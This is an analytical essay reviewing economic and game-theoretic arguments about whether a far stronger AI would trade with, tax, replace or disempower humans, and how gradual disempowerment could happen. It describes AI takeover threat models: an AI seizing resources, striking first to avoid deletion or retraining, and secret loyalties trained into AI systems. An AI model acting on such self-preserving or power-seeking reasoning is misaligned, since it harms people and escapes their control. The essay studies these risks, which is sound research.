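People who expect a far stronger AI to take from humans often point out that humans do not trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that this comparison is misleading because ants could do a lot for us, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, digging tunnels and chasing other insects off crops. Humans cannot get these services by force, since killing a colony yields only dirt and a few crumbs.

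Grace estimates what it would cost to pay ants to clean the floor of a small cafeteria. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost around $3 as sugar, and she raises this to $5 to draw them away from foraging. Meat ants can strip a carcass at roughly 70 grams a day, more than the weight of crumbs she would expect on the floor. A colony could therefore clean it for about $5 a day, while light cleaning by people costs around $35 an hour in the United States.

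In her view, people don't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what they want done or promise them anything in return. Ants may also lack the memory to keep an agreement they made five minutes earlier. Humans and AIs can talk to each other, and even a very simple exchange could help both. If people could warn the ants in a kitchen to leave, the ants would live and people would save the effort of killing them. People might likewise offer to move out of an AI's way.

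Communication makes trade possible, but the stronger side may still have better options. Dogs understand commands and do valuable work, yet people own and breed them instead of hiring them. Beekeepers take a hive's honey and leave just enough food for the bees to survive the winter. Grace also concedes that ants can do many things people can't, whereas AI will probably eventually be able to do everything people do. She expects people to remain useful in some niches for a while after AI becomes very powerful. How long people remain useful matters more than whether the two sides can communicate.

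In *But why would the AI kill us?*, written partly in reply to Grace, Soares argues that a capable AI would stop trading with people once it could "rearrange your atoms into an even better trading partner", or into a drone that needed no payment. He thinks people keep cows partly because nobody can yet turn the same matter into something more useful. If lab-grown meat becomes cheap, the number of cows might fall as steeply as the number of horses did after the invention of the car.

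The appeal to atoms is the weakest part of this reply, because human bodies consist mostly of common elements that an AI could get elsewhere. The reply is stronger if it refers to the land, water and energy that people use. An AI would then compare what it gets from people with what machines could produce from the same resources. A commenter on Soares's post objected that people might also be valuable for science. That could be a reason to keep some people alive, but an AI might need only a small group to study, or just records of them.

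### How the weak can restrain the strong

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) accepts much of the pessimists' case but still expects people to avoid the worst. The AI in his model gives human welfare no weight. It wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. He asks when the AI would take everything people have, and each version of the model puts them in a weaker position than the last.

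In the mildest version, people can still punish theft, for example by fining the AI or cutting its electricity. The AI gains most if it steals and goes unpunished, less if it trades, and least if it steals and is punished. It will therefore trade if it believes people would punish it for stealing. But people will punish it only if that costs them less than the theft would. If punishing the AI meant shutting down data centres at a cost of $10 billion, the AI could take $9 billion worth of zinc and expect no punishment.

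Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, each with its own territory. People who lose everything can take their skills to a rival that steals less. The local AI can avoid this by "skimming", or taking only part of what they produce. Let S be its gain from taking everything, T its gain per period from skimming, and s what it can still get per period after people have fled. Its discount factor, δ, is the weight it gives to a gain one period later. Skimming is at least as good as stealing when

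T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If the AI gets 10 by taking everything, 6 per period by skimming, and 2 per period once people have left, it will skim as long as its discount factor δ is at least one half. Thompson compares this to a market in which AIs compete for people by robbing them less.

The threat of leaving works only if the AI wants what people produce. If it wanted their land, their leaving would help it. People would also need a rival AI willing to let them in, and Thompson accepts that the AIs might collude.

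In Thompson's third version, people have nowhere to go. He borrows from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting hold on a territory taxes people instead of plundering them, because people who lose everything produce less the next year. The same inequality applies, with T now standing for the yearly tax and s for what the AI can take from people it has already ruined. Thompson thinks an AI would be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. It might even commit to a fixed tax so that people would invest more.

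He therefore warns against designing AIs to care only about the short term, which other researchers have proposed as a way to make them less likely to seek power. If such an AI became powerful anyway, it would have more reason to plunder. He also applies the model to slavery, where a patient owner would feed and educate its slaves and treat their illnesses if this increased what it could extract from them. In this version, people survive but are permanently disempowered.

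In the bleakest version, the AI has only one chance to take from people, so it has no interest in their future output. People respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance. It will do so if the zinc, allowing for the wait, is worth at least as much as its next best option. If the zinc is worth 10 and that option is worth 8, the AI will pay as long as waiting reduces the zinc's value by no more than 20%. Thompson adapted this version from a model of how producers in precolonial west central Africa dealt with bandits.

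This seems the least secure of the four protections. An AI strong enough to take all the zinc might also be strong enough to force people to make it. It could also accept the zinc and then take back any payment people hadn't already eaten or used. Thompson's model leaves out both possibilities.

He concludes that the very worst outcome occurs only if people cannot impose credible sanctions, they have no exit, and the AI is short-sighted. If any one of these conditions is clearly false, he argues, the AI has reason to leave people something.

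### Taxing people or replacing them

Apart from sanctions, everything that protects people in this model depends on the AI wanting what they produce. Thompson defends this assumption by appealing to comparative advantage. An AI might be better than people at making zinc, but its computing power would have better uses, such as interstellar engineering, so it would leave zinc production to people.

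A simple calculation, which is only an illustration and not part of Thompson's model, shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose people would produce 1 unit a year on their land if nobody taxed them, and that they produce less as taxes rise. At a tax rate of t, they produce 1 − t, so the AI collects

t × (1 − t).

A 10% tax brings in 0.09 units a year. A 90% tax brings in the same amount, because people then produce very little. A 50% tax brings in the most, 0.25 units a year.

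Suppose the AI could either tax people 1/4 each year or seize everything once, for a gain of 1, after which people would produce nothing. If it values next year's income at δ times this year's, the tax is worth (1/4)/(1 − δ) in total, which is more than 1 if δ is above 3/4. An AI with a δ of 0.9 would tax people. An AI that faced a 30% chance each year of losing everything to a rival would have a δ of at most 0.7, so it would seize everything even though it had no natural lifespan.

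So far the calculation supports Thompson. But the AI might also replace the people with machines on the same land. If the machines produced m units a year after upkeep, they would be worth m/(1 − δ), while taxing people is worth (1/4)/(1 − δ). The denominators are the same, so if machines yield more than 1/4 a year, replacing people is better for the AI however patient it is.

The machines could earn the AI more even if they were less productive than the people they replaced. At a 50% tax, people produce 1/2 and keep half of that, which leaves 1/4 for the AI. The AI would keep everything its machines made, so it would earn more from machines that were only slightly more than half as productive as the taxed people.

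Replacing people would probably also require a large initial investment, and in that case a long enough view would lead an AI to replace them, though Thompson expects a long view to protect them. Suppose the machines yield 0.3 a year, and installing them takes 1 unit after subtracting whatever the AI seizes in the process. The machines earn 0.05 a year more than the tax, so they are worth installing only if 0.05/(1 − δ) is more than 1, which requires δ to be above 0.95. With these numbers, an AI plunders people if δ is below 0.75, taxes them if it is between 0.75 and 0.95, and replaces them if it is higher.

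The worst outcome therefore requires his three conditions only while the AI gets more from people than it could get from the resources they use. Comparative advantage does not guarantee that it will. Thompson's defence treats the AI's computing power as scarce, but an AI that could build more machines could use some to make zinc and others to design spacecraft. Land and energy, which people also need, would eventually become scarce.

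The threshold of 1/4 comes from a made-up formula, so it can't be used to predict dates. Today's robots are too unreliable to replace most physical workers. If Lee is right that replacing them will take decades, an AI that gained power before then would do better by employing or taxing people. Even after that, an AI might leave some people alone on land where machines would earn little, at least until it had used up the better sites.

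Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that wants nothing people own but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that greater harm would give them a stronger incentive to find a way to do so. People would be willing to pay, but they might have nothing the AI wanted. If sparing them delayed its expansion into space, they could not replace the stars it lost by waiting.

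Humans might be able to offer to save the AI time instead. If human workers could get its first factories running a month earlier than its robots could, their help would make up for a month's delay later on. But the humans would have to do the work first, and by the time the AI had to keep its side of the bargain, it would no longer need them.

### AI rights as a basis for peace

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also treat the difficulty of making credible promises as the central problem. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) considers "moderately powerful" AIs, meaning ones that have some chance of escaping human control but would run a real risk in an all-out conflict. These AIs have goals that differ from people's and can anticipate what people will do.

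At present, AI companies own their systems and can delete or retrain them at will. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals has a strong reason to replace it with one that shares 80%. An AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first, and people who foresee the attack have a reason to strike before it happens. Neither side can safely stop at a limited attack, because the other might recover and strike back. The company would also receive most of the benefit of replacing its AI, while everyone else shared the risk of retaliation.

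Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. They use the payoff numbers only to rank the outcomes by each side's preference.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

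If people leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. If they attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. People face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each.

Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects people to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that giving AIs a right not to be deleted would be enough. People could still make a protected AI work for them, and in one version of the game the AI's payoff is then 1,500 and people's is 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, and people prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone.

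But this result is fragile. The AI needs more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement to leaving the AI alone. If a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, the total would be too small to satisfy both. The AI would also have reason to doubt that people would respect its rights for long, since every improvement in its treatment would come at their expense. If people expected the AI to become stronger, they might attack while they still could.

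Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies already can. An AI could, for example, provide a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use for its own goals. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because after a breach "there would be no one left in the aftermath to sue". But courts can enforce ordinary deals, and years of such deals could make peace worth more to each side than defeating the other.

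The table gives a rough idea of how much trade would have to be worth. If it adds more than 2,000 to each side's payoff from peace, neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too, so each has to trust the other to some extent. If trade adds 3,000, peace is the better choice for a side that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to keep it. If trade adds 10,000, a probability of just over 11% is enough. (These figures extend the game for illustration and assume that trade changes nothing except the payoff from peace.)

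Rights would also give AIs something to lose. A court could fine an AI that owned property, whereas an AI that already expected deletion would have no reason to fear a fine. This seems to be the most useful part of the proposal while courts can still enforce their judgments. However, without these rights an AI would need human allies to hold property and make contracts, so granting them could help it become independent sooner. Salib and Goldstein consider the danger that AIs would use their rights to gain power, but think it is smaller than it seems.

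Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument may not apply to an AI so strong that it needs nothing from people and risks nothing by attacking them. In the table, an AI certain to win would get at least 5,000 by attacking, whatever people did. It would keep the peace only if trade with people was worth at least 2,000 to it. Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep human work valuable for longer than most people think, perhaps even to some superintelligences. But the tax calculation shows that an AI could find human work valuable and still prefer to use people's land for machines.

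Peace might also fail before the AI stops needing people. If both sides could predict roughly when that would happen, people would have a reason to attack while they could still win, and the AI would have a reason to expect an attack. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids this outcome because it makes both sides richer. Their argument is more convincing if nobody knows when, or whether, the gains from trade will end.

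### Whether rival powers usually coexist

In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Salib and Goldstein say that these rights could reduce the danger from AI for the same reason that they reduce danger within economies and between countries. A more general version of this idea is that rivals usually coexist. Most species that could harm each other cooperate, keep their distance or ignore each other, and most countries are at peace most of the time. Optimists infer that extermination would be an unusual outcome between humans and AI too.

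Most of these cases are poor guides to what an expanding AI would do. People ignore most plankton because they have no other use for the water it lives in. They have done much more harm to species living on land they wanted to farm, and a count of surviving species leaves out the ones they drove extinct. An AI that wanted a large share of Earth's land and sunlight would compete with humans for them, as farmers have competed with wild species for land.

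Optimists also argue that greater ability makes a weaker rival easier to avoid as well as easier to destroy, so it should not make destruction more likely. This would be reasonable if staying away took only effort, but the AI would also give up whatever it could have produced on the land it left to people. A more capable AI could produce more there, so it would lose more by leaving people alone, while removing them would take less effort.

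Peace between great powers has often depended on each being able to hurt the other. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided direct war for more than 40 years with almost no help from trade, but each could have destroyed the other's cities. This fits Thompson's case of credible sanctions and gives no reason to expect peace between people and an AI they can't harm.

Trade between equals has also failed to prevent war. Salib and Goldstein suggest that commerce may be why economically interdependent countries fight less, but they also mention that fear of a rising power arguably caused the First World War. Germany was one of Britain's largest trading partners in 1913, so commerce did not overcome that fear.

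The Cherokee in the American South are a closer comparison, because settlers could talk, trade and sign treaties with them. For much of the 18th century, the Cherokee supplied colonists with deerskins. By the 1820s they had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper, but settlers wanted their land for cotton and, after 1829, for gold. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Nobody enforced the ruling, and in 1838 soldiers began driving about 16,000 people west. By a common estimate, 4,000 of them died.

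The Cherokee were still productive when they lost their land. They lost it because others expected to gain more by using it themselves and no court could stop them. They survived as a people partly because the government moved them to territory that few settlers yet wanted. When settlers wanted that land too, Congress broke up the tribe's shared holdings in the 1890s and 1900s. People who moved out of an expanding AI's way might gain only a similar delay, unless the AI had some other reason to stop.

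## How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how people could lose control of the world without any AI deciding how to treat them, as an AI would in trade, taxation or theft. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on human work. If AI did that work instead, people would lose this source of influence over all three, even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

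This argument mainly tests the independence and no-bargain premises. Employers and governments have to bargain with people whose work, taxes and obedience they need, and AI could end that need. The argument holds if companies and governments can prosper without looking after people and competition favours the ones that stop doing so, even if no AI has goals that leave out human survival.

### What keeps economies, cultures and states responsive

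Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and companies mostly make what people want because people have wages to spend. People also steer companies deliberately, by going on strike, boycotting products or avoiding jobs in industries they think harmful. If AI replaced workers, the money once spent on their wages would go to whoever owned the AI, and companies would make what those owners wanted. An industry that nobody wanted to work in could use AI instead of workers.

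Kulveit and colleagues expect ordinary competition to cause this loss of influence. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments can act faster than one that waits for a manager's approval, and it pays no minimum wage or payroll tax for the AI. Students who expect AI to do a job within a few years have less reason to train for it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people gives employers another reason to use AI.

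Culture, including beliefs and habits as well as art, has depended on people in a different way. Ideas can spread even if they harm the people who hold them, but an idea that ruins its followers usually dies out with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the United States in the mid-19th century and have almost none today. If AIs wrote, recommended and read most of what circulated, a harmful idea could keep spreading after it had ruined its human followers.

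Kulveit and colleagues see an early example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney did little harm, and culture is the part of the argument with the least direct bearing on human survival. Culture matters here mainly because people who can't agree about what is happening to them will find it hard to organise against it.

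States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need pushed rulers to build more inclusive institutions. Britain, for example, gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, after a war that had required millions of them as soldiers and factory workers. But New Zealand had given women the vote in 1893 without such a war, so need cannot be the whole explanation.

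AI could weaken the connection through taxes first. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how much the taxable income from work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and capital receives 40% of income, the maximum is 46% of GDP. If capital's share rises to 90%, the maximum falls to just under 10%, and at 99% it is about 1%. A government in that position would have to tax AI companies or their owners, and would have more reason to fear losing the companies than losing its citizens' goodwill.

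Officials and judges also have some freedom to apply the law less strictly when it would harm people. AI might apply the law more consistently and with less corruption. But if AI also drafted and interpreted laws, the laws could become so complex that citizens would need an AI to understand them, and politicians might approve measures they could not assess.

### How the systems weaken one another

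Using one of these systems to repair another could create new problems. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, for example, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. A government could also protect people from manipulative AI content by deciding what AIs may publish, but this would give it more control over how citizens understood the government itself. Giving citizens more direct power would reduce that danger but leave policy more exposed to manipulated opinion.

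Influence also spreads from one system to another when people don't intend to protect anyone. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape public attitudes and government policy. An AI company could do the same to prevent limits on automation. Its profits would grow as automation spread, while the workers it replaced would have less money to campaign against it.

This does not prove that the systems will fail together. Governments in many countries eventually restricted smoking and tobacco advertising, although the industry was rich and many of its customers were addicted. The campaigns for these restrictions relied on doctors, voters and courts that the companies did not control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken all three at once, which the tobacco industry never did.

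### From lost influence to lost means of survival

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two levels of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence over what happens shrinks, though they may become richer. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs, although the economy as a whole is rich.

| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
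|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live well, but most spending serves AI-run projects | People cannot afford food, land or energy |
| Culture | Human art flourishes but has little influence | AI-driven ideas harm people, who can neither follow nor change them |
| State | Elections continue, but AI does most of the governing | The state treats people as a nuisance or a threat |

Suppose people direct 95% of all spending, and their income grows by 3% a year. AI-run companies direct the other 5%, on projects that serve no human customer, and their spending grows by 20% a year. After 50 years, people are more than four times as rich, but they direct less than 1% of spending. Nobody has become poorer, so the change might cause little alarm.

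People could go hungry if AI-run projects competed with farms for land and energy. Suppose a family spends 15% of its income on food, and the price of food rises by 7% a year compared with other goods. After 50 years, the same food costs slightly more than the family's entire income, even though that income buys about four times as much of everything else. If the price rises by 4% a year instead, food takes about 24% of the income, which is unpleasant but survivable. The outcome depends on how fast the price of necessities rises relative to incomes.

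Necessities could also disappear from sale. A fertiliser factory or a refrigerated port needs enough customers to cover its fixed costs. If people's share of spending became tiny, the owners might convert them to more profitable uses, and people might be unable to buy what they needed even if they could pay the old price. Entertainment and conversation could remain almost free, since AI would produce them cheaply.

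In the past, hungry people have had ways to make governments act. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no famine had ever taken place in a functioning democracy, because a government that has to win elections has a strong reason to prevent one. High prices would therefore not be enough to starve people unless they had also lost the influence that makes governments respond to them.

A family that grows its own food could also lose its food supply through ordinary law, as long as nobody with power objects. If the family owns its field, a data-centre company can't take the land just by offering a higher price. But suppose the government charges a 1% tax on the value of land. If demand from AI companies raises the value of a hectare from $10,000 to $1 million, the tax rises from $100 to $10,000 a year, which may be far more than the crop is worth. The family then has to sell unless the government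 makes an exception. A government could also order a compulsory purchase.

### States that live on oil

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine develop the political side of this argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of online essays. They define the intelligence curse as powerful actors losing their incentive to invest in people once AI can do the work. In their view, states came to care more about people over the past few centuries because of liberal ideas, greater wealth, and the strength states gained from free and educated citizens. They argue that AI would add to wealth and have uncertain effects on liberal ideas, but states would no longer need free and educated citizens to be strong.

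Suppose educating a child costs a government $150,000 and raises that child's lifetime earnings by $600,000. If the government taxes the extra earnings at 30%, it gets back $180,000, which more than covers the cost. If AI reduces the gain in earnings to $200,000, the government gets back only $60,000. It might still pay for the child's education, but it would need a reason other than tax revenue.

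Drago and Laine compare this with rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing their citizens. The Carnegie Council, an American institute for ethics in international affairs, explains that a small group of foreign experts can extract the oil, so rulers who control the revenue have little incentive to invest in their people's education or health. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, describe a large body of research that links oil to autocracy, weak bureaucracies, civil conflict and slow growth.

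Nigeria fits the pattern well. The economists Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian calculated that the country earned about $350 billion from oil between 1965 and 2000, at 1995 prices, but that income per person was no higher in 2000 than in 1965. The military ruled for most of those years. Nigeria also had a civil war and deep regional divisions, so oil may not fully explain the stagnant incomes or the military rule.

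Norway, which found large amounts of oil in 1969, does not fit this pattern. It saved much of the revenue in a public fund that now owns more than 1% of the world's listed shares, and Norwegians have remained among the richest and freest people in the world. They already had universal suffrage and a capable civil service when the oil money arrived. Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, pairs Norway with Botswana as successes, and considers the variation among resource-rich countries more interesting than the average effect of resources. Botswana was one of the world's poorest countries at independence in 1966, but it used its diamonds to grow quickly and kept holding elections.

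Drago and Laine accept Norway as a model for the best case, in which society is much richer and everyone lives well on income that doesn't come from anyone's work. They expect this society to be more unequal than today's Norway and to give people born without capital little chance of gaining power. Even this may be too optimistic, because Norway's government still needs its citizens. Most of the country's output comes from outside the oil industry, and Norwegians staff its hospitals, ministries and army. Norway shows that good institutions can survive a windfall, but no country has yet had to maintain them when nobody's work is worth anything.

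Saudi Arabia is an intermediate case because its citizens have few political rights but many live comfortably. In early 2011, as protesters brought down the governments of Tunisia and Egypt, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. His government did not need most citizens' taxes, but it had reason to fear an uprising. Citizens had kept their strategic relevance after losing much of their economic relevance. Whether people keep that strategic relevance in a world with advanced AI depends largely on whether police and soldiers are still human.

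### Armies that no longer need soldiers

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their threats. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this restrains them. Rulers can't do too much harm to the population their soldiers come from, and the soldiers may refuse an order. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev and sent elite units to storm the Russian parliament. The units refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

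Suppose a coup requires 20 commanders, each with a 10% chance of refusing, and a single refusal stops it. If they decide independently, the coup succeeds about 12% of the time. If it requires only two such people because a robot army carries out their orders, it succeeds 81% of the time. Real commanders watch one another, so one refusal often leads to more, though an early success may lead the rest to comply. Still, having fewer people who can refuse generally means less protection against a coup.

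Weapons have changed the distribution of power before. Drago and Laine cite research on the ancient world, where bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could have the best weapons. Iron was common enough to arm many foot soldiers, and power became less centralised. A robot army could reverse this change, because its owner would need factories and computing power but very few people.

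In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group might seize a country this way. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AIs that obey no one else. A developer could train secret loyalties into systems that an army later uses. Or a few people could keep the most capable AIs for themselves and use them to plan a coup or write cyberweapons. The report recommends auditing AIs for hidden loyalties and adopting rules that forbid them from helping with coups.

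Those measures could in principle protect people better than soldiers do, since a well-designed robot would refuse an illegal order every time. Drago and Laine are unsure whether AI would make coups easier overall, because fewer people would have to go along with one, but software permissions could give the lawful authorities tighter control of the army. Their uncertainty seems reasonable, but tighter control would help citizens only against a usurper. A lawful government that wanted to ignore its citizens would also have an army that could not side with protesters.

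### Living on capital and public money

The main reply is that people do not need to work to live well. *Life after work* (2025), published by Mechanize, the automation company that Barnett co-founded, argues that people could live on income from capital and public transfers. Retired people already do so. They collect pensions and keep their homes and shares, although many will never work again.

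Rapid growth would make even small holdings valuable. If capital earned 20% a year after inflation, someone with $5,500 could draw $1,100 a year, roughly the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, without spending any of the original sum. But the poorest half of the world's people own only about 2% of its wealth, so many would have too little even for that and would depend on transfers.

Governments might not have the money for those transfers in time. AI may replace office workers before robots can do physical work, and Drago and Laine think growth fast enough to fund a generous basic income will come only with general-purpose robots. In the meantime, governments would have more people to support and less tax from wages. A country with no AI companies would also have less to tax, and richer countries rarely pay benefits to foreigners abroad.

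Irwin and colleagues propose a partial solution, a tax on each use of an AI model. AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word, and the tax would be a percentage of that charge. The country where the customer lives would collect it, so countries that buy AI services but don't sell them would still get revenue. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

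Such a tax could raise money that a government would otherwise lose. But by Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning, it would also make the government more dependent on AI companies and citizens more dependent on the government. The tax would pay for people's needs without giving anyone a reason to keep paying.

Alaska's experience shows how insecure such payments can be. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Two years later, voters elected a new governor who had promised a larger dividend. Alaskans could punish politicians for the cut because their votes still decided who held office.

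People could lose influence even if they own shares and land outright instead of relying on transfers. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that ownership is not enough to keep power when technology is changing rapidly. Kulveit and colleagues report that he gives the example of England's landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

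Millidge's example of the aristocrats is good evidence that a group can lose power, but it supports relative disempowerment more than absolute disempowerment. The House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911, yet more than a century later some of the same families still own valuable parts of London. The aristocrats kept much of their wealth after losing their influence because the courts continued to protect property.

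Property depends on other people respecting a claim or somebody enforcing it. In 1972 Idi Amin, Uganda's military ruler, gave most of the country's Asian minority 90 days to leave, and his government took their homes and businesses. They had owned a large part of the economy but had no army or court that could stop him. Uganda's economy shrank badly after losing their skills. If people's work had no economic value, a government could take their shares without losing useful skills.

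Retired people are safer than Uganda's Asians were because they vote, have working relatives, and live among people who expect to grow old themselves. If nobody worked, everyone would be in a pensioner's position, with no workers to defend the arrangement. Property could still last if the AIs that served as police and judges reliably upheld the law, and small shareholders would then need no power of their own. But someone could still change the law, and Drago and Laine are right to doubt an arrangement that leaves people comfortable only as long as others allow it.

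The capital reply is therefore a better answer to worries about poverty than to worries about disempowerment. It shows that people could live very well without wages, which Kulveit and colleagues also accept, but not that they would keep control over the institutions that protect their income.

### Whether people would resist

People might resist losing influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that the feedback loops they describe all make things worse, and that they leave out social mechanisms that could slow or reverse the process, such as protest, political conflict and changes in how people understand the way AI is affecting them.

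Jedlička, who works at the Czech Academy of Sciences, points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines two decades later. He expects AI to produce rival political groups, one of people whose livelihoods depend on AI and one of people it has displaced. Many of the displaced would be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the earlier workers were.

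He also doubts that the loss of influence would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stronger employment protections than the United States, and China's government keeps tighter control over companies. Early choices can also be hard to reverse, just as a railway gauge can outlast the reasons for choosing it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations about advanced AI become powerful enough to change its course. If enough people believed a warning about AI, they could therefore prevent the outcome it described.

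These are good reasons to doubt a smooth decline, but not all of the historical examples support his case. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and the machines stayed in use. Hollywood's writers did win limits on studios' use of AI in 2023, after a strike of nearly five months. But the studios still needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of leverage. Resistance is therefore more likely to succeed early, before AI can replace the people who resist.

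Jedlička accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades. The different countries he describes would also compete with each other. If one limited AI to protect its workers and fell behind, its rivals could gain power over it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the states whose people had the least influence might end up with the strongest economies.

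Another extension describes how governments might lose the ability to respond. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that AI systems built to attract attention would keep officials busy with visible crises. Experts on slower dangers would leave or move to emergency work, and governments would rely more on AI because fewer people could do the job. In his simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with the usual safeguards. The simulation rests on assumptions rather than data from real governments, so these estimates are weak evidence about when this might happen.

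### Measuring the loss of influence

Some loss of influence should be visible before it becomes permanent. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of GDP that goes to AI, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much popular culture people still create, and whether laws are becoming too complex to understand. They admit that it is hard to tell whether AI is helping people decide or replacing them.

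In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a user might form false beliefs, hand over moral judgments, or let the AI make personal decisions. Two of the researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The most common severe problem was a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users asked Claude to write every message in a romantic relationship and appeared to send the messages unchanged.

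In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe problems seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not say why, though the kinds of people who gave ratings may have changed. Users also rated conversations with these problems positively more often than average. That fits the worry that people may hand over control willingly, and that companies may encourage this by training models on user approval.

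The study mostly detects the potential for harm in a single conversation. It doesn't measure how much influence people have over companies or governments, and a user could make every decision independently and still live under a government that ignored them. Even for military AI, a much narrower field, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. Without such a framework, researchers can't say whether the world as a whole has moved closer to gradual disempowerment.

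People can lose one kind of power and keep another. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises Bales's three kinds of disempowerment. AIs might dominate people by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by making it harder to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by becoming the main influence on humanity's future. A comfortable shareholder in a country run by AI could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. The paper also argues that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems, so handing over a task does not always mean losing control of what matters about it.

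### Whether the argument reaches extinction

Delegation would also have to be irreversible to count as permanent disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who hand decisions to AI may keep the right to overrule it, the means to replace it and institutions that can change the arrangement. If AI ran a country's tax office but parliament could still replace it with people, citizens would not have lost control for good. Permanent loss of control becomes more likely if nobody remembers how to do the work, or if the AI also controls the police.

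Kulveit and colleagues make a reasonable case that this could happen. They say much less about extinction, which they think "could plausibly" follow because human life needs a lot of resources. Drago and Laine mention extinction only as the absolute worst case. Their argument is mostly about human elites who no longer need everyone else. Such elites might let billions of people die but would keep enough food and land for themselves, so humanity would survive.

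For everyone to die, even the owners and rulers would have to lose control, and AI-run industry would have to take or ruin what the last people lived on. Extinction therefore still depends on the conflict and capability premises. Institutions that ignored people could make both premises more likely to hold, since nobody would be able to stop the factories, but the loss of influence does not by itself establish either.

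The AI researcher Andrew Critch is far more pessimistic. In a 2024 essay that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he gave a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand control of the Earth to AI in a way that ends in extinction, through pollution, exhausted resources, war or a combination of these. He put most of that probability on a handover between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. For waste heat to cause extinction on that schedule, AI-run industry would have to start from the whole world's present energy use and double it roughly every year for about a decade. War or pollution could kill people sooner, but either would have to kill everyone. The account of how institutions stop needing people does not imply that industry would grow that fast or that war or pollution would leave no survivors.

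## How competition could end in extinction that no one intends

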